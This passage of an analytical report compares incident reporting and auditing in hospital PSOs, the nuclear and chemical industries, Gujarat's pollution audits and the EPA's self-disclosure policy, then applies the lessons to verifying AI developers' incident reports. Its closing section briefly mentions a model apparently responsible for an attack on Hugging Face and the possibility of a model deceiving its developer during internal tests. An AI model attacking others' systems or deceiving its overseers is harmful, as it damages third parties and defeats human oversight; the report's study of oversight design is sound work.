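Hospitals that had not joined a PSO most often complained that PSOs overlapped with other safety work (97%), such as internal programmes or the reports hospitals already owed to government. Workload mattered to 87% and doubts about the privilege to 75%. Each hospital could give several reasons, so the figures don't show that a stronger privilege would have persuaded three-quarters of them to join.

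Joining a PSO also does not mean sending it reports. Of the 56 PSOs that worked with general hospitals, 35 said it was a challenge that hospitals did not submit data. One PSO said providers who hesitated to submit written reports would still talk in "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from several hospitals discuss what went wrong. The PSO's membership had quadrupled since it began holding these meetings. If this is typical, the privilege may have encouraged discussion more than reporting, and a count of reports would miss much of its benefit.

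### The national database

The Act also provided for a national database to combine reports from all PSOs, so that a pattern too rare for one hospital to notice might show up across thousands. A contractor removes identifying details before the data enter the database, and neither AHRQ nor the rest of HHS can see who reported what.

The database took a long time to become useful. The contractor was ready to receive reports in 2012, but by 2017 it had released none to the database, because removing identifying details had also removed much of the data's value. The public website opened in June 2019. By then the number of records had grown from 740,000 in 2017 to 1.8 million, but three PSOs had supplied 87% of them.

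The database accepts only reports that follow AHRQ's standard definitions, and HHS OIG found that 31 of 74 PSOs neither accepted reports in that form nor converted them to it. The standard forms did not suit every hospital. One PSO said up to 80% of the events it received were categorised as "other", which makes patterns hard to find.

In 2022 the database still received only 200,110 reports, while a single PSO told HHS OIG that it collected 500,000 a year. Only 3 of the 44 PSOs that reported working with hospitals contributed that year. PSOs had little reason to pay for converting their data, since the national analysis offered mostly broad trends. Some hospitals also feared that HHS would see their reports and punish them, even though HHS has no access to names. In 2025 the inspector general concluded that after 20 years the programme's promise "remains unfulfilled", but credited PSOs with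 successes in particular regions and hospital systems.

AHRQ can't require PSOs to contribute. When several intermediaries compete and have no duty to share, each can hold a useful collection while nobody can see all the reports. NASA avoided this problem in aviation by running one national collection from the start.

### Did privilege increase reporting?

The evidence shows where reports are lost more clearly than it shows what the privilege changed. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events from October 2018. If every hospital had sent a PSO every event it had captured, the PSOs would have received 94, or 136 if hospitals had captured all the unclear ones. At least 130 events would still have been missing. The privilege might encourage hospitals to look harder for harm, but by 2018 PSOs had had about ten years to produce that effect, and most hospitals in the sample told the inspector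 general that they worked with one.

Hospitals also failed to pass on events they knew about. In the memo on external reporting, the inspector general found that Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that they had reported only 5. They reported 4 of the 9 infections covered by Medicare's rules, under which failing to report can reduce a hospital's payments. They reported 1 of the 8 events covered by state rules. Two of the events they did not report to the states had contributed to a patient's death.

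The difference between 4 in 9 and 1 in 8 fits the idea that penalties for not reporting increase reporting, but the numbers are far too small to establish it. The inspector general also counted "don't know" answers as failures to report. In several of the infection cases, the hospital had wrongly believed that the event did not meet the criteria, so even this second gap was partly due to hospitals not recognising reportable events.

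In the earlier sample, state rules covered 35 of the 293 events and hospitals reported 3 events to the states. Hospitals had not identified most of the 35.

Hospitals voluntarily told accreditors, professional groups and others about another 7 of the 79 captured events that no rule covered. That figure leaves out anything they sent to PSOs, because the Act protects the information. So the privilege has hidden how many events hospitals reported to PSOs, which is the number that would show whether the privilege works. The Act does allow disclosure for research that the health secretary has approved, so HHS could sponsor a study that matched harm in medical records against reports to PSOs.

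The privilege probably made hospitals more willing to share with one another what they already knew. The evidence for this is the importance members attach to it, the popularity of safe tables and the reluctance of some Florida hospitals. There is little evidence that it led staff to record more events. Medicare already required hospitals to track harm, and all 189 hospitals in the first study, which covered events in October 2008, before PSOs were well established, had reporting systems. Much of what a hospital could send to a PSO was therefore information it would have collected anyway.

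The court rulings could be used to test whether privilege affects what staff and hospitals record. If it does, capture rates should have fallen in Kentucky after 2014 and in Florida after 2017, compared with states where the protection stayed intact. The two federal samples contain too few events from any one state to show this, but a larger review of medical records could.

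## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industry associations compared

The American nuclear industry set up an association that inspects its members' plants and, according to people who know the industry, can get executives dismissed. The American chemical industry set up a programme with similar aims but let its members assess themselves. The nuclear association's power is surprising because a sector association depends on the firms it would have to discipline. It should therefore have much the same weakness as a patient safety organisation, which cannot punish a hospital for failing to report and which a hospital can leave if it dislikes the advice.

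Both initiatives followed disasters. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dates from 1979, the year of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, began in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

INPO seems to have changed how its members behaved, while the best-known study of Responsible Care found that members cut pollution more slowly than other firms. INPO has no comparison group, and the chemical studies measure emissions and accidents rather than incident reports, so neither case can show directly whether an association gets more incidents reported. Together, though, they help to explain when an association can make its members do something burdensome.

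### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

Utility chief executives incorporated INPO before the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. They feared that another accident at any plant would hurt them all. INPO's founding chairman described each licensed operator as a hostage of every other, an image that is also central to the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

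According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), when an incident occurs at a plant, INPO sends a confidential report to other operators so they can look for the same problem in their own plants. INPO also inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. It gives the plant a numerical grade and keeps the inspection report confidential. The industry helps to write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision on them, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS.

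If a plant does not improve, INPO takes the problem higher up the company, as far as the board. The CSIS slides list leadership changes and even a shutdown among the possible results. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its influence partly to the grades and partly to pressure from the rest of the industry. He also mentions a conference for chief executives, where the head of a badly graded company has to face the other chief executives.

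A poor grade also raises what the utility pays for insurance. The insurer imposes this penalty, so INPO does not have to, and the insurer has its own reasons to want accurate grades. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes both INPO and the insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited as important to how the industry works.

Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. According to CSIS, senior executives reviewed the organisation and responded by giving it more authority. The chemical industry's experience suggests that weakening it would have been easier.

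INPO manages to both receive confidential reports and inspect plants, which is hard for one organisation to do. Its inspectors visit whether or not an operator reports an event, so an operator that hides one risks being found out. Confidentiality reduces the harm an operator risks by reporting, while insurance rates increase the penalty for being caught hiding an event. Without an independent count of events, nobody outside the industry can easily check how well this works.

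The evidence that INPO made plants safer is also mostly testimony. Rees's book rests on well over one hundred interviews, and he considers INPO highly successful. Ellis has an obvious interest in reaching the same view. Utilities have continuously maintained their membership, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so there are no long-standing non-members to compare them with. Three Mile Island also changed how the government regulated plants and how utilities ran them, and these changes would probably have improved safety somewhat even without INPO.

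### Peach Bottom: early warnings and a late shutdown

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of INPO's private pressure because the dates of some of INPO's warnings are public. The dates appear in records compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety and is not neutral about the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company.

Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology* reports that in a December 1984 evaluation INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. A year later INPO concluded that the decline had continued. The chronology also describes an evaluation that listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. Some operators had been reading unauthorised material. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the head of the company that staff would not improve "until you personally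 acknowledge the need" for change.

The NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors on 31 March 1987, citing misconduct by operators. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

INPO found the problem early, and Pate's language was much blunter than one would expect from a trade body writing to a paying member. But at least 27 months passed between the first of these warnings and the shutdown, and the regulator closed the plant. Peach Bottom is therefore stronger evidence that an association can detect a failing member than that it can correct one by itself.

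INPO's pressure on its members is more credible because its confidentiality has limits. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice given its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The paper does not name the plants, though the one shut down may have been Peach Bottom. An INPO member that ignores a warning knows that the warning might reach the regulator, a threat that NASA cannot make to pilots.

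### Davis-Besse: a fault that inspection and sharing missed

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten into the steel. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for a long time. The plant had a programme for finding such leaks but did not carry it out effectively, and maintenance staff had missed the signs several times.

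According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an official task force concluded that the event was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the rest of the industry had failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. Two plants had suffered this kind of corrosion in 1987. In 1993, the industry and the NRC considered whether undetected nozzle leaks could cause such extensive damage. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* explains that they judged it unlikely because they expected somebody to notice a leak first.

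The industry had the information and drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the problem was not a missing report from another plant. INPO's system for sharing lessons, by then more than twenty years old, did not correct the error, and its inspections did not prevent the damage.

According to Ideastream, INPO later sent utilities a confidential report in which it blamed Davis-Besse for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same. The public learned about the report only because someone leaked it to the New York Times. Outsiders would want to read a warning about the whole industry, but INPO's members might be less frank with its inspectors if they expected every such report to become public.

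### Responsible Care's codes

The chemical industry's main problem in the 1980s was its reputation. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a well-run firm could do little about this by itself.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The association's members, about 180 companies, produced more than half of the industry's output. The programme had ten principles and six codes, covering matters such as pollution, workers' safety and relations with neighbours.

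The codes required firms to have certain procedures but not to achieve specific results. One code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason was fear of antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another. The association also needed members, who paid for its main work of lobbying. Jennifer Nash observes that firms can get many of the benefits of that lobbying without joining, so an association that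 imposes costly rules risks losing members and getting nothing in return. In her account, associations have taken this risk only in industries that the public distrusts.

In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, where firms could leave the work to others.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories must report their emissions of certain toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Around 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

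Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so when King and Lenox measured pollution, they weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the spill size that triggers emergency reporting. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

Large plants also pollute more than small ones, and making some products is dirtier than making others. For every narrow sector and year, King and Lenox therefore estimated how emissions varied with a plant's size, s, which they measured by its number of employees:

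E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here E* is the predicted emissions for a plant of that size in that sector. The plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus E*, on a standardised scale. A firm's score is the average of its plants' relative emissions, with larger plants given more weight, and a fall in the score counts as improvement.

Suppose, ignoring the standardisation, that a plant emits 120 units when the prediction is 100. The next year it emits 110, but the prediction falls to 80 because similar plants have improved faster. The plant has cut its pollution, but its excess over the prediction has grown from 20 to 30 units, so its relative performance is worse. "Slower improvement" in this study can therefore mean that members polluted less each year but fell behind comparable firms.

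Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. So were larger firms, firms that specialised in chemicals, and firms whose names or brands business students recognised, all of which had more to lose from the industry's bad image. Poor performers had a further incentive to join, because membership could make them look like everyone else. King and Lenox call this adverse selection, an economics term for a scheme attracting the least desirable participants. They found no sign that dirty firms rushed in or clean ones left later, so the mix was present from the start.

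Members' relative emissions then improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. But that comparison relied on firms joining or leaving during the period, and few did, so it had little data. King and Lenox concluded that the data did not firmly establish harm but did not support the claim that membership had sped up improvement.

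The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But while other firms improved faster after 1990 than before, members continued at roughly their earlier pace. This may be because Responsible Care drew attention to the firms outside it, which then felt more pressure to clean up.

The firms themselves reported these emissions figures. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully or accurately than other firms, and so looked dirtier than they were. If the programme made members more candid over time, they improved faster than the data show. The study cannot show whether the programme changed the reporting, because it measures pollution through those same reports.

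### A better reputation without faster improvement

Responsible Care did seem to help firms in another way. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They measured how other firms' share prices moved in the five days after each accident, relative to what would be expected from the market as a whole.

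Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms with plants in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible. Accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than before, but when another firm had an accident, members lost no less than non-members.

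Other things also changed after 1989, so the timing alone does not prove that the programme was responsible. Barnett and King checked whether the memory of Bhopal was fading and found no clear sign of it. They think the most likely mechanism was communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours and told local officials about the plants' risks, so an accident came as less of a shock, and the association helped coordinate the response when one happened.

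If that is right, the association protected the industry's reputation without making members cut pollution faster. This could weaken self-regulation over time, because firms have a reason to police one another only while they are harmed by one another's failures, and successful public relations reduces that harm. Unlike a fishing community trying to preserve its fish, an association concerned mainly with reputation can turn to publicity before improving its members' conduct.

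### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care looks better when the measure is accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which firms must report by law.

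This estimate depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that in the raw data members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. Their model implies that the members' rate would have been 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members. That is a large adjustment, though some adjustment is reasonable because members tended to run more hazardous plants.

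The researchers relied on the fact that the law already required some firms to cut certain air pollutants. Responsible Care's pollution code cost those firms little extra, so they were more likely to join for reasons unrelated to accidents. The method fails if the same legal duty also made plants safer, for instance because firms replaced old equipment. The researchers argue that this is unlikely because controlling fumes and preventing explosions are different jobs.

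A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents, which are the hardest to conceal, is not statistically significant. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents somewhat, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 69%.

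Finger and Gamper-Rabindran plausibly explain why members might prevent accidents but not pollution. An accident costs the firm money through liability and insurance, and managers can reduce the risk at little expense by being more careful. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and leaders of better firms pressured the others at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a firm could spend a lot and get little back. Telling outsiders about an incident is more like cutting pollution, because an AI lab benefits from fixing a dangerous fault, but disclosing it mostly benefits other people.

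The association eventually tightened the programme. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association said that year that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, all members needed third-party certification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* says a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

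Two studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification, which should have addressed the most obvious flaw. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant change in accidents relative to non-members. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

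One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a firm has the right procedures without checking whether they work. Certifiers, like other paid auditors, may also have weak incentives to fail the companies that hire them.

The association's own figures are more flattering. It called 2023 its members' safest year, with no deaths and an injury rate of 0.64, down from 0.74 in 2022, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. These figures do not compare members with other chemical firms, so they cannot show whether the programme deserves the credit.

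### Why one association had more power over its members

At least five differences could explain why INPO seems to have had more influence. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, especially since most of the differences would predict the same result.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate after one firm's accident | Strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker |
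| Power to sanction | Appeals to company boards; higher insurance rates | Expulsion, which the association never used |
| Credible regulator | The NRC could close a plant | Regulators enforced the law but not the codes |
| Independent detection | Regular inspections by INPO | Self-assessment, though emissions data were public |
| Few direct rivals | A few dozen utilities with limited competition | Well over 100 firms, many of them competitors |

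Shared fate explains why both industries organised themselves, but not why the results differed. Barnett and King cite a study that found electrical utilities' shares lost value after Three Mile Island, and they found much the same for chemical firms after Bhopal. But the two industries had different ways to protect themselves. Chemical companies could reassure the public, while utilities also had to satisfy a regulator that had its own inspectors and was harder to reassure through public relations.

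The two associations differ more clearly in their power to sanction members. INPO could bypass a manager and go to the board, and a bad grade raised a utility's insurance rates. Responsible Care's only formal penalty was expulsion, a clumsy threat because it has no milder form and ends the association's influence over the firm. A member could also avoid expulsion by resigning first. Leaving INPO would have been harder, because a utility would have had to explain its departure to its insurer and the NRC.

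Much of INPO's power came from the regulator. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that an association may need well-informed outsiders with the power to punish. Peach Bottom fits this account, since the plant closed when the NRC acted. The accident study fits too, since Responsible Care seemed to work better where the law and the courts already made failure expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new body would come in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

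The regulator risks relying on the association instead. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from the complaint of an NRC official who thought in 1987 that his agency had given in to industry pressure. The NRC and the association still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety to other governments. At Davis-Besse, the regulator and the industry had agreed on a mistaken judgement in 1993, so neither could correct the other.

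The chemical industry introduced independent detection in 2005, when certification began sending outsiders to check on members, and left most of the other conditions unchanged. Neither emissions nor accidents clearly improved. This is some of the best evidence from either industry because it compares the same programme before and after the change. It suggests that inspection achieves little if firms that do badly face few consequences, although stricter inspection might have done better. In the nuclear industry, INPO's inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

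The public could detect poor performance more easily in the chemical industry than in nuclear power. King and Lenox discovered that members were lagging by using plants' reported emissions, which anyone could look up. INPO's grades were not available to the public. An association that keeps its findings secret may well be stricter with its members, but outsiders cannot verify that.

The number of firms matters because members of a small group can notice when one of them is not contributing enough. INPO had 27 members, according to the NRC's report, and King and Lenox note that regulation also reduced competition among utilities. An operator that told another about a faulty valve was therefore unlikely to lose customers over it. There are even fewer leading AI developers, some of which already belong to an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but they compete for the same customers and staff.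 They could easily see who was not reporting, but would have more reason than utilities to use a rival's report against it.

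## Pollution control: paid auditors and self-disclosure

Third-party certification did little for Responsible Care, possibly because chemical companies hired their own certifiers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which companies could not choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 polluting plants, paid the auditors from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. False readings fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less. This is the strongest causal evidence from any of these industries on how to design an intermediary, although the new system did not get more plants to file reports.

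The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces the penalties for violations that firms find and disclose themselves. Many facilities have done so, but the violations they disclosed were typically minor, and facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had recently visited.

### Auditors that plants chose and paid

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

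Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though the rules looked strict. The board could strike off an auditor for false reporting and shut a plant that filed no audit, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so it seems many auditors did not take all the measurements they reported.

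The board thought the audits were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked a court to end the audits, complaining that the board did not follow them up, but the court refused.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 around Gujarat's two largest cities, and most of the plants made textiles. The old system continued at 240 plants. At the other 233, the researchers and the board made four changes:

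- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- they paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

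Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. These repeat measurements, or back-checks, gave the researchers an independent count, which most incident registers lack.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
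| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Plants that filed an audit for 2009 | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that filed an audit for 2010 | 64% | 70% |

"Just below the limit" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of dust readings broke the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. An auditor who makes up a reading slightly below the limit saves the cost of measuring and is unlikely to attract attention. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, so some apparently did not measure clean plants either.

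The third row of the table compares auditors' readings with back-checks. Under the old system, back-checks found about 56% of all readings within the limits, while auditors reported almost 85%. The new system cut this gap by 23 percentage points. A statistical correction for plants that did not file an audit lowers the estimate to 19 points.

### Cleaner plants, but no more reports

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and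 0.14.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the board reserved harsh penalties mainly for extreme violations, so honest audits gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to clean up. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

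The reform made the audit reports that plants filed much more accurate, but it did little to get more plants to file. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no audit, much as before the experiment. Some had closed or said that the rules did not cover them. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at plants that had filed, the effect on pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided the audits altogether.

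### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately and doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. The experiment therefore can't show whether firms could safely keep choosing their auditors if someone else checked the auditors' work, which would be useful to know for AI.

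Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in 2010). The same firm was less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. So the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system, or from auditors having more money overall.

The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, a year before the bonus, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect. Their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but no plants had assigned auditors without a bonus in the second year, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. The back-checks probably mattered too. After engineers had visited one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at plants under the old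 system, presumably because it realised those might be checked as well.

The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if auditors began to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Who does the auditing

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often rely on private auditors to check working conditions. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected standard. A few weeks later it burned down, killing hundreds of workers. Some were trapped behind locked exits, which the standard prohibited.

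*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, which agrees with the results from Gujarat. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had less experience or training, was all male, or included someone who had audited the factory before.

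A returning auditor may look mainly for the problems found last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. Training and experience help auditors see what a factory is hiding. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn, for instance, to detect child labour when no children are present on the day of the audit.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment because auditors were not assigned at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. The study also counts the violations that auditors recorded rather than those that existed. Still, the results suggest that having someone other than the audited firm pay the auditor would not be enough to make an audit reliable, since an honest auditor can still miss violations.

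### The EPA's offer to firms that report themselves

A firm can usually audit itself more cheaply than it can hire an outside auditor, but it may avoid doing so for fear that regulators could use the findings against it. The EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, is meant to remove that fear.

Civil penalties for breaking US environmental law generally have two parts, EPA explains. One depends on how serious the violation was, and the other takes back whatever the firm saved by not complying. A firm that meets all nine conditions of the policy pays nothing for seriousness, but the EPA can still take back the savings. The policy's main requirements are that the firm:

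- finds the violation through an audit or another systematic check, and not because of a government inspection;
- discloses it within 21 days, a period set by EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000);
- corrects it, within 60 days according to Stafford, in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, and prevents it from happening again;
- has not committed the same kind of violation repeatedly or caused serious harm.

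If the firm found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, it gets a 75% reduction instead. The EPA also generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of firms that qualify.

Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by delaying a new filter, and the penalty for the seriousness of the violation is $100,000. If an inspector finds the problem, the factory owes $150,000. If the factory's own audit finds it and the factory qualifies in full, it owes $50,000. If an employee happens to notice the problem, the factory owes $75,000. The factory never profits from breaking the law, and it has a reason to set up regular audits.

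The policy withholds leniency when an inspection has already revealed the violation. In this respect, it is closer to Kaplow and Shavell's model than the waiver for American pilots is.

### Mostly minor violations

Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. The EPA refused to reduce penalties on grounds of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. This could mean that the agency was generous or that firms rarely brought it serious cases.

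Some evidence supports the second reading. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and was more likely to involve reporting duties and less likely to involve emissions. According to SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, the EPA said in 2008 that many disclosures concerned small paperwork problems. The agency announced measures that year to attract disclosures of more serious violations.

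The comparison does not prove that firms were hiding serious violations. Inspectors probably concentrate on serious problems, so the violations they find will look worse than average even if firms disclose everything they know. But the total number of disclosures is a poor measure of the policy's success, because thousands of disclosures about late forms could matter less than one concealed leak.

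### Inspections make firms more likely to disclose

The business scholar Michael Toffel and the legal scholar Jodi Short, who also worked on the supply-chain study, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them, had taken enforcement action against them, or had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Other research found more disclosure under the policy in industries and regions with frequent inspections, and among hazardous waste facilities that inspectors visited often.

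This fits the inequality R < qD, since the Audit Policy lowers the cost of reporting (R) and an inspection raises the firm's estimate of the chance of discovery (q). But inspectors tend to visit facilities they suspect, and those facilities may have more to disclose, so fear of discovery may not explain all of the association. Managers can also learn from an inspection that they had been breaking a rule.

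*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted their attention to other firms. An earlier version (Toffel and Short, 2008) divided facilities covered by the Clean Air Act by their past records. After disclosing, those with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and they received fewer inspections. The study found no such evidence for facilities with poor records. The summary of the 2011 version does not make this distinction, so it is unclear whether the improvement it reports extends to facilities with poor records. Firms also chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been trying to improve.

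Regulators can learn something about a firm from its disclosure because disclosing has a downside for the firm. Toffel and Short contrast the Audit Policy with voluntary programmes that require almost nothing of firms that join, so that membership is weak evidence about a firm. Admitting a violation to the regulator is a more convincing sign of good intentions. A confidential intermediary therefore faces a trade-off, because making reporting easier and safer should bring in more reports, but each report will reveal less about whether the firm deserves trust.

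Rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections also means that dishonest firms can disclose minor violations to help hide serious ones. Suppose a firm is hiding a serious violation and would lose 40 if regulators found it. If disclosing some late paperwork lowers the chance of discovery from 0.25 to 0.1, the firm's expected loss from hiding the violation falls from 10 to 4. In hazardous waste enforcement, facilities that disclosed violations faced fewer later inspections, and those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. This is the opposite of the 2008 finding for air pollution, so regulators may not always be good at deciding whom to trust.

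### Checking what AI developers report

A body that verified AI developers' incident reports could borrow much of the Gujarat system. It could assign auditors to labs and pay them from a levy on all labs, so that no lab could drop an auditor for being too critical. Auditors would also have less reason to worry, as METR did, that their reports might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in.

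In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in 2009. Far fewer organisations can audit a frontier AI lab, so choosing among them at random would achieve less. These organisations might also hope for other work from the same labs. AI auditors may need months to learn how a lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients, but Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded fewer violations when even one member had visited before. A verifying body would have to weigh auditors' knowledge of a lab against the benefit of sending new ones.

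Back-checks would be much harder to copy for AI incidents. A factory chimney is usually still smoking ten days after an audit, and a second engineer can measure it with separate instruments. An AI incident is normally over by the time an auditor arrives. Running the model again may not reproduce it, because agents can behave differently each time. The developer may also have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI had done with the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The second auditor would often have to read the same logs as the first. If the developer had never recorded the event, or had left it out of the files it handed over, both auditors would miss it even if they were honest.

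Incidents that reach other people's computers are an exception. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the breach, and researchers found other cases in the public logs of a web security service. Auditors could compare such records with what the lab had reported. They would have no similar outside records if a model deceived its developer during an internal test.

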